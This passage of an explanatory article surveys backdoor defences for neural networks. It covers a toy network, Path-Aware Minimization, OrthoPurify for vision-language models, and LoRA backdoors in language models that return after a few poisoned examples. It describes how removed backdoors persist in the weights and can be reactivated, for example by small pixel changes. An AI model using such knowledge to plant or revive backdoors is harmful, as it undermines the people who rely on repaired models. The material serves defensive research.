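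They also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired networks. They altered each triggered image further, by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, and the attack success rate rose by 66 percentage points on average. The changes had little effect on a clean network, partly because the researchers added a penalty for fooling clean networks after an earlier version did so.

### Why a low attack success rate doesn't mean clean weights

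In the three-pixel network, a backdoor can stop working and still be in the weights. After the attack, the second hidden unit has a weight of 3 on the corner pixel. Suppose a defence gives the first unit a weight of 3 on the same pixel. On a picture with a white corner, the two contributions cancel and the output is 2x₁ − 2x₂, which always has the right sign. The attack success rate is now zero, and the outputs for ordinary pictures are unchanged.

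But the weights are now further from the clean ones, because two are wrong instead of one. If later training lowers the first unit's new weight from 3 to below 1.8, the network again gets the picture (0.8, 0.2, 1) wrong.

Min and colleagues found something similar in deep networks by mixing the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original. With ordinary defences, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up somewhat more than half of the mix. With exact purification, the rate stayed low until that share exceeded about 80%. They conclude that ordinary defences leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored network.

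Min and colleagues' defence, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the network further from the backdoored weights. At each training step, it calculates the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights and applies that gradient to the current weights. After the same extra training, the attack success rate averaged 4.6% across the four attacks. Accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 94.6% for the backdoored networks. The step size was 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a real owner wouldn't know which attack to expect. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the step size by checking that clean accuracy stays above a set level.

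Even resistance to relearning doesn't prove that the weights are clean. Against two of the four attacks, the network treated with exact purification resisted relearning better than the network that had never been backdoored. The purified network had probably learned to ignore the trigger, which the clean network had not encountered in training.

Later tests of other defences had mixed results. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports results on road signs for the version of the attack that does not change the weights. The paper's own pruning method, IMS, kept the attack success rate below 50% in only half the cases. It was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and slightly more vulnerable than SAU.

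*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* compares OrthoPurify with two pruning methods on a vision-language model. The pruned models regained high attack success rates with as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the rate for OrthoPurify's model rose more slowly. The comparison didn't include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it doesn't show whether OrthoPurify's model relearned the backdoor as slowly as a clean model would learn it.

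Language models can relearn a backdoor even faster. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a defence that removes one direction from a LoRA adapter, the small set of weights added in fine-tuning. The defence reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but one epoch of training on five poisoned examples restored it to 100%. The original model and a harmlessly trained adapter both stayed at 0% after the same training. With a more thorough version of the defence, the rate was 48.7% after one epoch and 100% after two.

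### Three different guarantees

**Restoring the original weights** gives the strongest guarantee if the original network was clean, because it covers every trigger, including ones nobody has thought of. Only the exact recovery theorems offer this guarantee, under strict conditions on the network's size and the noise. Even a perfect repair keeps a backdoor that was already in the starting weights or that lies within the span of the training data.

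A useful guarantee has to cover every input, because triggered inputs are rare and a model with almost any successful backdoor already behaves like a clean one on most inputs. The 2024 methods of Goldwasser and colleagues provide such a guarantee for tasks with the right structure.

Most published defences offer evidence only that no known trigger works. This evidence covers the triggers that the researchers tried and the weights at the time of the test, so anyone who fine-tunes a repaired model on new data should test it again.
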